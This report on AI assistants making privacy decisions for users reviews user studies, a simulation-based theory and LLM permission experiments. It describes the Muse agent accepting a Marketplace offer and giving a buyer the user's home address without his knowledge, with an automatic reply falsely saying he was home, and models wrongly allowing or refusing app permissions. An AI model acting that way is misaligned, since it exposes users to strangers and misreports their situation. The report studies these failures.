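# Privacy decisions made by AI assistants on users' behalf: what user studies show about privacy preference, trust and perceived risk

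## What privacy decisions do AI assistants make, and how are people's reactions measured?

An AI assistant is software that runs on a large language model and carries out tasks for a person. People also call it an agent when it acts through other programs, such as a mailbox or an online shop. Most of these tasks involve personal data, so the assistant must repeatedly decide what to share, with whom and when. A delegated privacy decision is the assistant's choice to share, withhold or ask about personal data on the person's behalf. Researchers study which of these decisions users accept, and whether acceptance is closely related to users' stated preferences, trust and perceived risk.

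In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched that month, handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported for the Associated Press that Muse accepted an offer for a keyboard and gave the buyer Robb's home address, both without Robb knowing. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, took the timeline from a screenshot Robb posted. The buyer arrived around 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 an automatic reply from Robb's account falsely confirmed that Robb was there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

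Meta first responded that in similar cases Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and asking for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer had already arrived. According to Grantham-Philips's updated story, Robb had granted Muse an "always allow" permission when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, and his pickup address was part of a template for replies to buyers. He had assumed that Muse would check with him anyway. The permission he had granted covered the disclosure, but he still did not want it. Muse also made a clearer mistake, which Meta acknowledged, when it suggested a price for another item that was $100 below the minimum Robb had set. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how often such things happen.

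### The kinds of decision

The address was shared in a message, and choosing what to put in a message or form is probably the most common privacy decision an assistant makes. It is easy to overlook because the person is thinking about selling a keyboard. The automatic reply also disclosed personal information, since it revealed whether somebody was at home, and a stranger could act on that.

An assistant may also grant access to data, such as by letting an app read a phone's location. Access exposes more than a single message does because nobody has sorted through the data first. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Users and companies may also disagree about whether the user granted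 access. The columnist Jason Aten reported that Muse had read notifications from his Mac, including messages, without his permission. A Meta spokesperson replied that the integration is entirely opt-in and that a user has to switch on two separate settings first.

AI assistants also set privacy controls, such as who can see a post, whether a provider may reuse a conversation, and which sensors stay on when guests visit. These controls differ in whether anyone has to obey them. *AI-Driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner, 2025), a review of 41 technical papers, distinguishes permissions, which an operating system should enforce, from preferences, which only express a wish. Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked websites not to follow the user, was a preference. Users often cannot tell whether a social network's audience setting is a permission or a preference,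 because they cannot see how the platform works internally.

Lastly, an assistant could give consent, for example by answering a cookie banner. European data protection law defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's own wishes. A general instruction given to an assistant weeks earlier may not meet that definition. Morel and colleagues had planned to examine how privacy assistants handle consent, but found that none of the 41 papers dealt with it.

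### How much the assistant decides alone

The same decision can leave the person with very different amounts of say. An assistant may only recommend a choice, which the person then carries out or ignores. It may act, but ask each time before it does. It may ask only when it detects a risk. Or it may decide alone. (Researchers have also varied these levels in an experiment, to see what they do to trust.)

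Muse's position on this range varies with the action. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate control system, Sentinel, that stands between Muse and the outside world. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. SiliconANGLE adds that the system first looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and notifies the user only if it finds none, which is the step that matters for Robb's case. For purchases, however, GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta says Muse has to come back to the user every time, even if the user has already linked a shop or stored card details.

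With a standing permission, the assistant therefore no longer asks. After Robb chose "always allow", it replied to his Marketplace messages without asking him each time, and the permission seems to have covered both the address and the offer. An assistant that asks only when it lacks permission may not ask when there is a risk. Most people would consider it risky to send a home address to a stranger for a late-evening pickup, but a permission already covered it.

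Adding more prompts may not solve the problem. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. The company's approach is to require approval for more sensitive actions, let lower-risk ones proceed once the user has authorised them, and allow permissions limited to a certain task, service, transaction or period. That seems reasonable, but somebody still has to decide which actions are sensitive, and the software's classification evidently differed from Robb's.

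### Earlier privacy assistants

The idea of handing privacy choices to software is older than language models. From about 2013, researchers built personalized privacy assistants, programs dedicated to helping people with permissions on phones, sharing on social networks or sensors in connected devices. A common method was to define a few privacy profiles, each a set of default settings, and assign a new user to the closest one based on their past choices or answers to some questions. Evidence from users is limited. Of the 41 papers that Morel and colleagues reviewed, only 15 tested the assistant in a user study. Nine of those studies were rated low or very low on a standard checklist of research quality, and only two were rated high. Just one of the 41 papers used large language models. People's reactions to the older assistants may also not carry over to Muse, because users of those assistants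 wanted help with privacy, whereas Robb wanted to sell a keyboard and the privacy decisions were part of that task.

### What researchers ask people

User studies rely heavily on questionnaires in which people rate statements on a scale, often with five or seven points. Five terms recur in these studies, and people tend not to distinguish them in everyday speech. In the table below, the statements for concern, trust and risk come from a widely used questionnaire by Malhotra, Kim and Agarwal (2004). The other two are illustrations fitted to Robb's case.

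| Term | Meaning | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy preference | What a person says they want done with their data, in general or in a given case | "The assistant may give a buyer my address without asking me." (illustration) |
| Privacy concern | How worried a person says they are about the use of their data | "It usually bothers me when online companies ask me for personal information." |
| Trust | The belief that the assistant or its provider will act competently and in the person's interest | "Online companies would be trustworthy in handling the information." |
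| Perceived contextual risk | The harm a person expects from sharing certain data with a certain recipient in a certain situation | "In general, it would be risky to give the information to online companies." |
| Satisfaction | A person's own favourable judgment of a privacy choice or its outcome | "I am satisfied with what the assistant shared for me." (illustration) |

Malhotra and colleagues built their questionnaire around a scale of privacy concern they named Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC). People rate its ten statements on seven points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four statements are about collection, meaning how much data companies take and whether the person gets a fair return for it. Three are about control over what happens to the data, and three are about awareness, meaning whether companies say openly what they do. The researchers surveyed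 742 people face to face. Those with higher concern tended to trust online companies less and to see more risk in giving them information. These are survey correlations, so they cannot establish that concern came first. Groß (2021) re-examined the scale and recommended dropping two items because they measured their part of it poorly.

Researchers still often use IUIPC to get a single number for how much somebody cares about privacy. But its wording dates from a time when the worry was companies collecting data from their customers. In Robb's case, a company's software passed his data to another private person on his behalf. A high IUIPC score might predict unease about Meta holding the address, but it is less clear that it would predict how somebody feels about a buyer getting it.

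Robb never filled in a questionnaire, but his published remarks show why the five terms need separate measures. He did not mind buyers having his address, which he had put in a template for them, but he minded Muse agreeing to a pickup before he had. A general score for concern would not capture a preference that specific. He also trusted Muse specifically to check with him first, which may have made the broad permission look harmless to him. His view of the risk depended on his circumstances. He lives in a building with security, and he told the Associated Press that it could have been far worse had a stranger turned up at the home of "someone more vulnerable". The expected harm would have been quite different in that case, even with the same data and the same kind of recipient.

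People can also want an agent's help without trusting it. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says he would love to have an agent do some of his administrative work, but he does not trust any commercial agent with his email, bank details or health records. He worries that outsiders could exploit the agent or that it could go beyond its user's instructions. These two risks call for different safeguards, but a single question about trust would not distinguish them.

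### Privacy as a matter of context

Much of this research takes its idea of a privacy violation from contextual integrity, an account of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this account, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it belongs to, not that it stays secret or that people control every piece of their data. For example, a patient can appropriately tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor would violate the patient's privacy by giving the same information to the patient's employer.

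Nissenbaum describes any flow of information by five parameters: who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about (the subject), what type of information it is, and under what condition it is transferred. She calls this condition the transmission principle. The condition might be that the subject has agreed, that the recipient will keep the information confidential, or that the law requires the transfer.

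In Robb's sale, the sender was his account, operated by Muse, the recipient was the buyer, the subject was Robb, and the type of information was his home address. None of that is unusual on a site where people collect used goods from each other's homes. But Muse broke the condition for sharing the address. By custom, and as Robb expected, the seller gives it out after settling on a buyer and a time, and Muse gave it out before Robb had settled on either. A rule that listed addresses as sensitive would not have captured this condition, and would also have blocked every ordinary pickup.

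Information is often about someone other than the person who sends it. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading a person's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to this. Studies that ask only the user whether a decision was acceptable leave these people out.

Researchers can use the five parameters to design vignette studies, in which people say what they would do or accept in an imaginary situation. A researcher can hold four parameters fixed, change the recipient from a friend to an employer, and see how much the ratings change. These ratings measure each respondent's own preference, whereas a norm is shared by a community. Averaging many preferences may approximate a norm, but an individual can have good reason to want something else. For example, someone hiding from a violent former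 partner would not want an assistant to follow the usual custom about pickup addresses.

### Four outcomes that studies often merge

Suppose a researcher reports that people "accepted" an assistant's privacy decisions. This could mean at least four things.

It could mean that they were willing to use the assistant, as Robb was before the incident. Afterwards he disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but he said he would consider re-enabling it, and he has since been testing a rival agent. Willingness to use an assistant depends on all its benefits and drawbacks, including the work it saves, so it is a poor guide to what people think of any one disclosure.

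A favourable reaction to an assistant's privacy decision could mean that the person agreed with that particular decision. Researchers can test this by having people make the choice themselves and counting how often the assistant's choice matches. This method gives a percentage, but it treats the person's own choice as the right answer. People's choices often differ from the privacy attitudes they state, which researchers call the attitude-behaviour gap or the privacy paradox. An assistant could therefore match what someone does and still go against what that person says they want.

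Satisfaction differs from agreement because it also depends on how things turned out. If Robb had been at home that evening and the buyer had paid and left, Robb might well have been pleased with the sale, even though the same address would have gone to the same stranger under the same permission. He might not have noticed the disclosure, and a satisfaction rating can only reflect what the person knows about.

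Actual protection is whether the data stayed where it should have. Measuring it requires a standard independent of the person's opinion, such as a count of the data an assistant disclosed that the task did not need. A related term, over-permissioning, means allowing access to data that the task does not need. Protection and satisfaction can move in opposite directions. For example, an assistant that refused to give any buyer Robb's address would protect his privacy but fail to sell his keyboards. Protection is also the hardest of the four to repair, because the buyer still knows where Robb lives even though he has withdrawn Muse's permissions for most of his apps.

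## Do privacy preference, trust and risk together predict satisfaction?

Robb's complaint about Muse combined a preference about when a buyer should get his address, trust that the agent would check with him first, and a judgment of how dangerous the visit could have been. Together, these factors may determine how satisfied people are with the privacy decisions an assistant makes for them. The information scientist Ece Gumusel (2025) states this idea most explicitly in *Multiverse Privacy Theory for Contextual Risks in Complex User-AI Interactions*, as a formula with a weight for each factor. No users took part, and the correlations in the workshop paper come from randomly generated numbers, so they are not evidence for the formula even though they look strong.

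### The formula

Gumusel imagines a system that makes a series of privacy decisions. For each decision, it can choose between several actions, and each action can have several outcomes. Gumusel calls each possible outcome, with its probability, a "universe", after the idea in physics that every possible outcome happens in some parallel world. The mathematics doesn't depend on parallel worlds existing.

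The utility of an action, meaning how good it is for the user, is a weighted sum:

utility = α × preference + β × security − γ × risk + δ × trust + ζ × demographics + θ × contextual integrity score

Preference is a number representing the user's privacy preference at that moment. Security describes how secure the system and its surroundings are, risk is how much risk the user faces in the current context, and trust is how much the user trusts the system. The demographic term combines the influence of attributes such as age, sexual orientation, political affiliation and familiarity with technology. The last term scores how well the action fits its context. The Greek letters are weights that a designer can adjust to make a factor count for more or less.

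To choose an action, the system multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose, as an invented example, that sending the address at once gives Muse an 80% chance of a smooth sale, with a utility of 2, and a 20% chance of a botched pickup, with a utility of −3. The expected utility is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. If Muse asks Robb first, the chance of a smooth sale is 70%, and there is a 30% chance that the buyer loses interest, with a utility of −0.5. The expected utility is then 1.4 − 0.15 = 1.25, so Muse should ask.

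Gumusel also accounts for future decisions. The value of the current decision is its expected utility plus λ times the value of the next one, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, the next decision counts half as much as the current one, and the decision after that counts a quarter as much. This could matter for a standing permission, which saves effort today but may lead to unwanted disclosures later.

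The formula is ordinary expected-utility reasoning, and the interesting claims are in its list of factors. But it has a problem even before anyone tests it against data. Preference, security, risk, trust and demographics describe the person and the situation, so as written they have the same value whichever action the system takes. Two actions can therefore differ only in their contextual integrity score or in how likely they make each outcome. For example, Robb's trust in Muse would add the same amount to sending the address as to withholding it.

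If preference has a positive weight in the formula, a stronger preference for privacy raises utility even when the assistant ignores that preference. But someone who cares a lot about privacy should be more pleased than others when the assistant respects their wishes, and more annoyed when it doesn't. To capture this, the formula would need a term for how well the assistant's action matches the user's preference.

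### Correlations from random numbers

To illustrate the theory, Gumusel ran a simulation of five universes over ten time steps. At each step a program generated random values for five factors and computed utility from them, weighting preference at 1.0, security at 0.8, risk at −0.9, trust at 0.6 and demographic sensitivity at 0.5. The formula already subtracts the risk term, so a negative weight would make risk raise utility. In the reported results risk lowered utility, so the minus sign is probably a slip in notation. Gumusel does not list the actions available to the system or the probabilities of the outcomes.

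Gumusel then tested five hypotheses by correlating the factors with utility. The correlations were statistically significant for preference (0.66), contextual risk (−0.61), trust (0.44) and the contextual integrity score (0.81). The correlation for security (0.16) was not statistically significant.

Five universes times ten steps makes 50 data points, and the published statistics match a sample of that size. For example, the 95% confidence interval for preference runs from 0.470 to 0.794. The usual method converts the correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which here gives 0.796, then adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the sample size, and converts both results back. With n = 50, the margin is 0.286, and the result matches the published interval to three decimals. The p-values, which measure how surprising each correlation would be if there were no relation, also match a sample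 of 50.

A p-value has little use here, because there is no doubt about whether the factors affect utility. The program calculated utility from them. One can even work out roughly what the correlations should be without running the simulation. Suppose the five inputs are independent of each other and vary equally widely, and leave out the contextual integrity term, for which Gumusel states no weight in the example. The expected correlation of each input with the weighted sum is then its own weight divided by the square root of the sum of all the squared weights:

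√(1.0² + 0.8² + 0.9² + 0.6² + 0.5²) = √3.06 ≈ 1.75

For preference this gives 1.0/1.75, or 0.57. The table compares the expected correlations with the ones in the paper.

| Input | Weight | Expected correlation with utility | Reported correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Security | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Contextual risk | −0.9 | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| Trust | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
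| Demographic sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.29 | not reported |

The signs and much of the pattern follow directly from the weights. The reported figures for preference, risk and trust are within about one standard error of the expected ones, which is ordinary random variation for 50 data points. If Gumusel had given trust the largest weight, trust would probably have been the strongest factor.

Security is the exception. Its weight is larger than that of trust, but its correlation is much smaller. The expected correlation of 0.46 is just above the published interval, which ends at 0.42. Under the assumptions above, a correlation as low as 0.16 would occur in roughly one simulation run in a hundred. This may be chance, or an assumption may be wrong. For instance, if security had varied a little under a third as widely as the other inputs, the same calculation would give correlations of 0.16 for security,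 0.63 for preference, −0.57 for risk and 0.38 for trust, all close to the published values. The paper doesn't state how widely each input varied, so this is a guess.

Gumusel suggests instead that people may care more about preferences, risk and trust than about technical security, or may not understand security levels well enough. Either could be true of people, but neither can explain a number that came from a simulation, where nobody had to understand security levels.

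The highest correlation, 0.81 for the contextual integrity score, is the least informative because Gumusel computes the score from the same five inputs as utility. Both rise with preference, security, trust and demographic sensitivity, and fall with risk. Any two quantities built this way will correlate strongly. Under the same assumptions, a plain sum of the five inputs, with risk counted negatively, would correlate with utility at about 0.97.

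Gumusel's score also leaves out most of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, judge a practice by comparing the flow of information with the norms of its context. The score has no input for who receives the information, what type it is or on what condition the sender passes it on, which were the details that mattered in Robb's sale.

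Gumusel words the results as findings about people, although nobody in the simulation had a preference or felt satisfied. Gumusel takes the correlation for preference to mean that people who care more about privacy benefit more from privacy decisions, and the one for trust as support for the hypothesis that trust "positively influences privacy-related satisfaction". A reader who skips to the table of results could easily mistake the simulation for a survey of 50 people.

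### What the theory offers, and what has followed

The paper is still useful as a proposal because its claims are specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike the common remark that privacy "depends on trust and context". Gumusel treats preferences as changing over time and proposes that a system consider several possible outcomes before acting. Gumusel leaves testing the theory to future work, and plans several surveys that would vary the scenario and respondents' demographics.

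No published study seems to have tested the theory on people yet. In July 2026, Gumusel's CV (2026) listed a follow-up paper on the theory, written with Madelyn Sanfilippo, as under review. None of the published surveys it lists mentions the theory in its title.

The closest study is *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026), a survey of 267 US chatbot users. Respondents gave low ratings on a five-point scale, averaging 1.98 for agreement that chatbots handle their data securely and responsibly and 2.18 for comfort with sharing personal information. But the researchers didn't ask how satisfied people were with any privacy decision, and the chatbots weren't making decisions on their behalf. The researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, and nearly three-quarters of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. The survey therefore gives some idea of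 how people rate risk and comfort, but it can't be used to set the weights in the formula.

### What correlations from real people would show

If somebody did the survey and found the same correlations as in the simulation, knowing how much a person trusts an assistant would help a company guess how satisfied that person will be. But separate correlations can't establish the hypothesis that privacy preference, trust and risk predict satisfaction together.

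Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. The published figures give 44% of the variation in satisfaction for preference, 37% for risk and 19% for trust. These shares can be added only if the factors are unrelated, and in people they are related, as Malhotra and colleagues found for privacy concern, trust and risk. Adding them anyway gives 100%, which would leave no variation for other factors to explain, such as whether the keyboard was sold.

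This overlap can make a factor almost redundant. Suppose trust and perceived risk correlate at −0.7 (an invented figure), and that their correlations with satisfaction are the published 0.44 and −0.61. Risk alone would then account for 37% of the variation in satisfaction. Adding trust would raise that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because nearly all the variation that trust could predict would already be predicted by risk. Researchers can check for this with multiple regression, which estimates what each factor adds when the others are held constant.

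A bigger difficulty is that a correlation doesn't show whether trust makes people more satisfied, and satisfaction also builds trust. Someone whose assistant has handled twenty sales well will probably trust it more than someone whose assistant sent a stranger to the door. Robb cut off most of Muse's access after the incident, so at least in his case a bad outcome made him less willing to rely on the agent. A survey that measures trust and satisfaction on the same day would find a positive correlation either way.

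Trust and satisfaction may also have a common cause. It could be the quality of the assistant, since a competent one earns trust and makes better decisions, or a general liking for technology. If such a cause correlates at 0.7 with both trust and satisfaction, and nothing else connects them, the two will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. That is more than the 0.44 in the simulation, yet persuading people to trust the assistant would not make them more satisfied. Frequent use could also explain some of the relation between perceived risk and protective behaviour. Gumusel and colleagues found that people who used chatbots several times a day perceived more risk and also said they were more likely to adjust their privacy settings.

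Correlations can also come from the questionnaire itself. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and someone in a bad mood may rate everything lower, which makes answers given in one sitting correlate. Similar wording has the same effect. In the 2026 survey, the scale for perceived risk includes a statement of worry, but also the statement that chatbots "demonstrate a commitment to safeguarding my privacy", which most people would take to be about trust. Another item, on whether chatbots successfully balance user experience with privacy, is close to a question about satisfaction. If a study correlated this scale with separate questions on trust or satisfaction, part of the correlation would come from this overlap.

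*On a Scale of 1 to 5*, a literature review by Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, found a shortage of validated scales for measuring how users perceive AI systems, with researchers adapting old measures or inventing their own. The same group made a first attempt to fill this gap in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (2025), for which they developed a questionnaire on trust, risk and fairness and gave it to 123 people in the US. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, to examine how far people distinguish the three. With so few respondents, the study can only be exploratory, but separate weights for trust and risk won't mean much until researchers establish how far people distinguish them.

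### Differences between people and changes within a person

Even without all these problems, a correlation could lead a company to the wrong decision. Most surveys compare different people at one moment, but the formula is meant to guide decisions for one person over time. A correlation across people can even have the opposite sign from the correlation within one person.

In an invented example, three people rate each week, from 1 to 10, their trust in an assistant and their satisfaction with its privacy decisions.

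| Person (invented) | Week 1: trust, satisfaction | Week 2: trust, satisfaction | Week 3: trust, satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Ben | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
| Cleo | 6, 8 | 7, 7 | 8, 6 |

Across all nine pairs of ratings, the correlation between trust and satisfaction is 0.6. Cleo trusts the assistant more than Ana does and is also more satisfied. But each of the three becomes less satisfied as their trust grows, and the correlation within each person is −1. Perhaps they grant the assistant broader permissions when they trust it more, and then more goes wrong. A company that saw only the 0.6 correlation might try to raise its users' trust and make them less satisfied.

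Gumusel's analysis pools its data in the same way, combining ten time steps from each of five universes. Pooling is harmless for independent random draws, but if five people had each answered ten times, their 50 answers would not be independent and the published intervals would be too narrow.

Researchers can separate the two relations by questioning the same people repeatedly. In *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2021) did this for privacy concern and the sharing of personal information online. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,403 people in Germany three times at six-month intervals. People who were more concerned than others shared slightly less, and people also shared slightly less at times when they were more concerned than usual. The researchers found no effect of concern on sharing six months later, and they caution that the causal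 relations remain unclear. An outside event, such as news of a data breach, could both raise a person's concern and reduce their sharing.

### A study that could test the hypothesis

A good test would have people use a working assistant for several weeks on tasks they care about, such as selling things or arranging appointments. The researchers would record each person's preferences for specific cases before the assistant handled any of them. They would ask about trust and perceived risk shortly before a decision, and about satisfaction afterwards, once the person had seen exactly what the assistant had shared. They would ask separately how the task turned out, to avoid mistaking satisfaction with the result, such as a good sale price, for approval of the disclosure. They would also check the software's logs to see what data it had actually sent.

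To learn about causes, the researchers would have to randomly vary factors such as whether the assistant follows the person's stated preference in a given case and how risky the recipient seems. The recipients would have to be members of the research team, so that an unwanted disclosure did no harm, and participants would need to agree beforehand that some decisions might go against their wishes. Researchers can't assign trust directly, but they could show a random half of the participants an accurate record of the assistant's past mistakes. This might change perceived risk as well as trust, so it would help to measure both again afterwards. Experiments of this general kind are feasible, since researchers have already randomised an agent's autonomy and personalisation to see how they affect trust.

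The researchers should drop the computed contextual integrity score. They could instead ask people whether a particular flow of information is appropriate, varying the recipient, the type of data and the condition for sharing it. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, used a survey experiment with 300 US ChatGPT users to study norms for sharing chatbot conversations, so people can evidently answer such questions. These ratings should come from different people than the satisfaction ratings, to avoid bringing back the shared-questionnaire problem.

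The study would also need more than 50 data points. Correlations in this field may well be as small as 0.2, and researchers need about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting one that size at the usual 5% threshold. Comparing several randomised conditions would take more people.

The researchers could estimate the formula's weights from half of the participants and use them to predict the satisfaction of the other half. The formula should predict satisfaction better than one that uses only task success, and better than one in which preference counts only through its match with what the assistant did. If people with strong privacy preferences were the most satisfied when the assistant followed their wishes and the least satisfied when it overrode them, no single weight on preference could describe both results.

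## Do assistants that follow stated preferences make choices people accept?

An assistant could ask its user in advance to write a few sentences about what they want to keep private, then take these into account in each decision. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, tested this with phone app permissions. They found that such a privacy statement brought a language model's decisions only slightly closer to those of the person who wrote it. When participants later saw decisions that contradicted their own, they accepted about half. But they had just read the model's reasons, so it is hard to tell whether they accepted these decisions because they were right or because the reasons were persuasive.

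### The app permission study

The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Huawei's Swiss company, chose app permissions because most people have dealt with them. They recruited smartphone users in the US and the UK through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of the 393 people who finished, they kept 307 and excluded those who had failed attention checks or seemed to have pasted in their answers.

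Participants imagined setting up an automatic permission assistant and answered four questions: how comfortable they are sharing personal information, how they weigh privacy against convenience, which kinds of information they find sensitive, and what makes them trust others. Their answers became the privacy statement, which took a median of about eight minutes to write. Participants either typed into a form or talked to a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions, and the questions were either about phones or more general. Neither the format nor the type of question had a significant effect of its own on how well the model later matched people's decisions.

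Each participant then decided on 52 requests. Of these, 36 named only an app and a permission, such as Uber and the calendar. The other 16 also described a situation, with screenshots. After excluding the answers "not sure" and "would never use this", the researchers had 14,682 decisions to allow or deny access.

A request without a scenario has no right answer, because it doesn't show what the app would use the data for. The researchers sorted the requests with a scenario into three kinds. For two of these kinds, they set a baseline, which was the answer they expected from a sensible user.

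| Kind of request | When it applies | Example | Baseline | Denied by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential (6 requests) | The user has started something that is impossible without access | WhatsApp asks for the camera when the user starts a video call | Allow | 8% |
| Sensitive (6) | Access has no apparent benefit, or is unrelated to the app's purpose or to what the user is doing | Instagram asks for the camera when the user likes a post | Deny | 55% |
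| Discretionary (15) | All other scenarios | Duolingo asks for contacts in exchange for a few days of its paid plan | None | 54% |
| No scenario (84) | Only the app and the permission are known | Uber and the calendar | None | 60% |

The baseline is a rough measure of protection, based on the researchers' own judgment and covering only twelve requests. By this standard, participants often granted too much access, allowing 45% of the sensitive requests. The researchers suggest they did so because they trusted the apps, which were all well known.

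### How much the statement helped

Groschupp and colleagues first had six language models decide on 111 requests without any statement of a user's preferences. Depending on the model, 75% to 86% of the decisions matched those of most participants. All six models allowed every essential request. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also denied all six sensitive requests, but Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 denied only three, fewer than the majority of participants did.

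However, more than three-quarters of participants agreed with each other on only 4 of the 15 discretionary requests. An assistant that always follows the majority will therefore often make the wrong choice for its user. The user's statement of preferences was meant to prevent this.

The researchers tested the statements with GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3. Newer models have since replaced both. With a statement, GPT-4o's agreement with individual decisions rose from 66.5% to 70.4%, and Mistral's rose from 67.4% to 69.9%. An assistant that denied every request would have matched about 56% of decisions.

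GPT-4o's gain was small because two changes partly offset each other. It allowed something the participant had denied in 10.4% of cases, down from 16.4%, but it denied something the participant had allowed in 19.2%, up from 17.2%. The statements therefore mostly made the model more cautious. The four-point gain in agreement may understate the benefit, since a wrong refusal is usually easier to undo than a disclosure.

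But the statements made one of the two models, Mistral, less safe on sensitive requests. It allowed access against the participant's decision in 4.4% of cases without the statement and in 8.8% with it. Groschupp and colleagues link such errors to people who had described themselves as very permissive. The model followed that description and allowed access they would have refused.

GPT-4o's defaults also persisted when it was given participants' statements. Of the requests without a scenario, 31 were denied by more than two-thirds of participants. Without a statement, GPT-4o denied 28 of these and allowed three. With the statements, it denied the 28 in 91% of cases on average, but the other three in only 35%. A few sentences about a person's general outlook may not be enough to override a model's defaults for an app.

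### Who benefited and who didn't

Individual changes in agreement varied widely around the averages, from a gain of 55 percentage points for one participant to a loss of 33 for another. With about 48 decisions per person, a loss of 33 points means roughly 16 fewer matches than the model would have made without any information about the user.

To find out why, the researchers read the statements of the ten people who gained most and the ten who lost most. Those who gained tended to have strong views and act on them, either allowing or denying nearly everything. One had written, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs". Some of those who lost had stated a strong view, for or against granting permissions, and then decided the opposite way. Others had written balanced statements and made mixed decisions, which gave the model little basis for predicting their choices.

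We can't tell from twenty extreme cases how common such contradictions are, but the cases are consistent with the finding that longer statements helped very little. The correlation between a statement's length and the model's agreement with its writer was 0.18, so length accounts for about 3% of the variation. Someone who denies everything can explain that in one line, and someone who contradicts their own statement won't become easier to predict by writing more.

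### Earlier choices as a guide

An assistant could instead infer what people want from their past choices. Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, using data from other researchers' surveys. One language model condensed some of a person's answers into a short profile, and a second model used the profile to predict that person's other answers.

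In a survey of 1,737 people in the UK about what a smart home assistant may share, profiles built from people's decisions about other sharing scenarios predicted 87% of their decisions. Profiles built from their general privacy attitudes predicted 67%. In a survey of 830 Americans about biometric login, the figures were 63% and 50%.

Even the 67% may have little to do with people's attitudes. For *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) sampled decisions from the same British survey, and in 65% of them the respondent had called the sharing unacceptable. A program that always answered "unacceptable" would have done nearly as well as the attitude profiles.

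The advantage of earlier decisions is probably smaller in practice than in these results. The decisions were answers about imaginary situations, and the British respondents had answered more than a hundred questions in the same format, a record that a new user doesn't have. When Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight of each participant's permission decisions as examples, overall agreement fell by about one point. The model again became more cautious, with fewer wrongful approvals and more wrongful refusals.

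Some people are also hard to predict from any record. Fawaz and colleagues compared the profiles that worked best and worst, and found that predictable people follow rules, such as never sharing their location. The rules can be unusual as long as the person sticks to them. One unpredictable respondent was happy to share fingerprints despite considering this very risky, but refused to share voice recordings despite seeing their use. Another would let almost everyone in the household except their partner see the addresses of their taxi rides. These respondents may have had good reasons that a survey doesn't record.

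Flemings and colleagues doubt that it is practical to expect people to spell out their preferences. Their system, ARIEL, instead infers what a user would decide from their earlier decisions. A language model first ranks types of data by how sensitive the user seems to find them, and ranks recipients and conditions in a similar way, using general norms to fill gaps. ARIEL then compares a new request with earlier ones that differ from it in at most one respect. If a user gave a bank their full Social Security number to open an account, they would presumably share part of the number for the same purpose, so ARIEL approves. If they refused a less sensitive request, ARIEL refuses the more sensitive one. When several earlier decisions apply, ARIEL follows the majority, and it asks the user if there is a tie or no earlier decision applies.

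At best, ARIEL cut the error in predicting approvals by about 40%, compared with a language model that was only given the earlier decisions. The measure leaves out requests that a system declined to decide, so it doesn't show how often the user would have to answer. ARIEL also relies on people being consistent, which the taxi passenger was not. It would have worked for Robb only if his earlier approvals had recorded his condition for sharing the address.

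Groschupp and colleagues also considered having the assistant ask the user when it is unsure, based on the probability the model assigned to its answer. They found a setting at which GPT-4o handled 64% of requests alone and never allowed anything the participant had denied. However, 30% of its decisions at this setting were refusals of something the participant had allowed. Overall it was right about 70% of the time, as before. The researchers also chose the setting using the same data they tested it on, so the assistant might wrongly approve some requests from new users.

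### Agreement after reading the model's reasons

So far, the participant's own choice has counted as the right answer. But participants may have been careless or misunderstood what an app does, so Groschupp and colleagues wanted to know what they would think on reflection. After making their own choices, participants each saw up to eight decisions that GPT-4o had made using their statement, along with its reasons, and indicated whether they agreed. They gave feedback on 1,298 decisions in total.

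Participants agreed with 73% of the model's decisions. This figure means little by itself because the researchers deliberately mixed decisions that matched the participant's own with ones that didn't. When the model matched the participant, 99% of the feedback was positive. In another 148 cases, the two differed only on whether to allow access always or just once, and participants accepted the model's choice in 77% of these. The 611 cases in which one allowed access and the other denied it are more informative.

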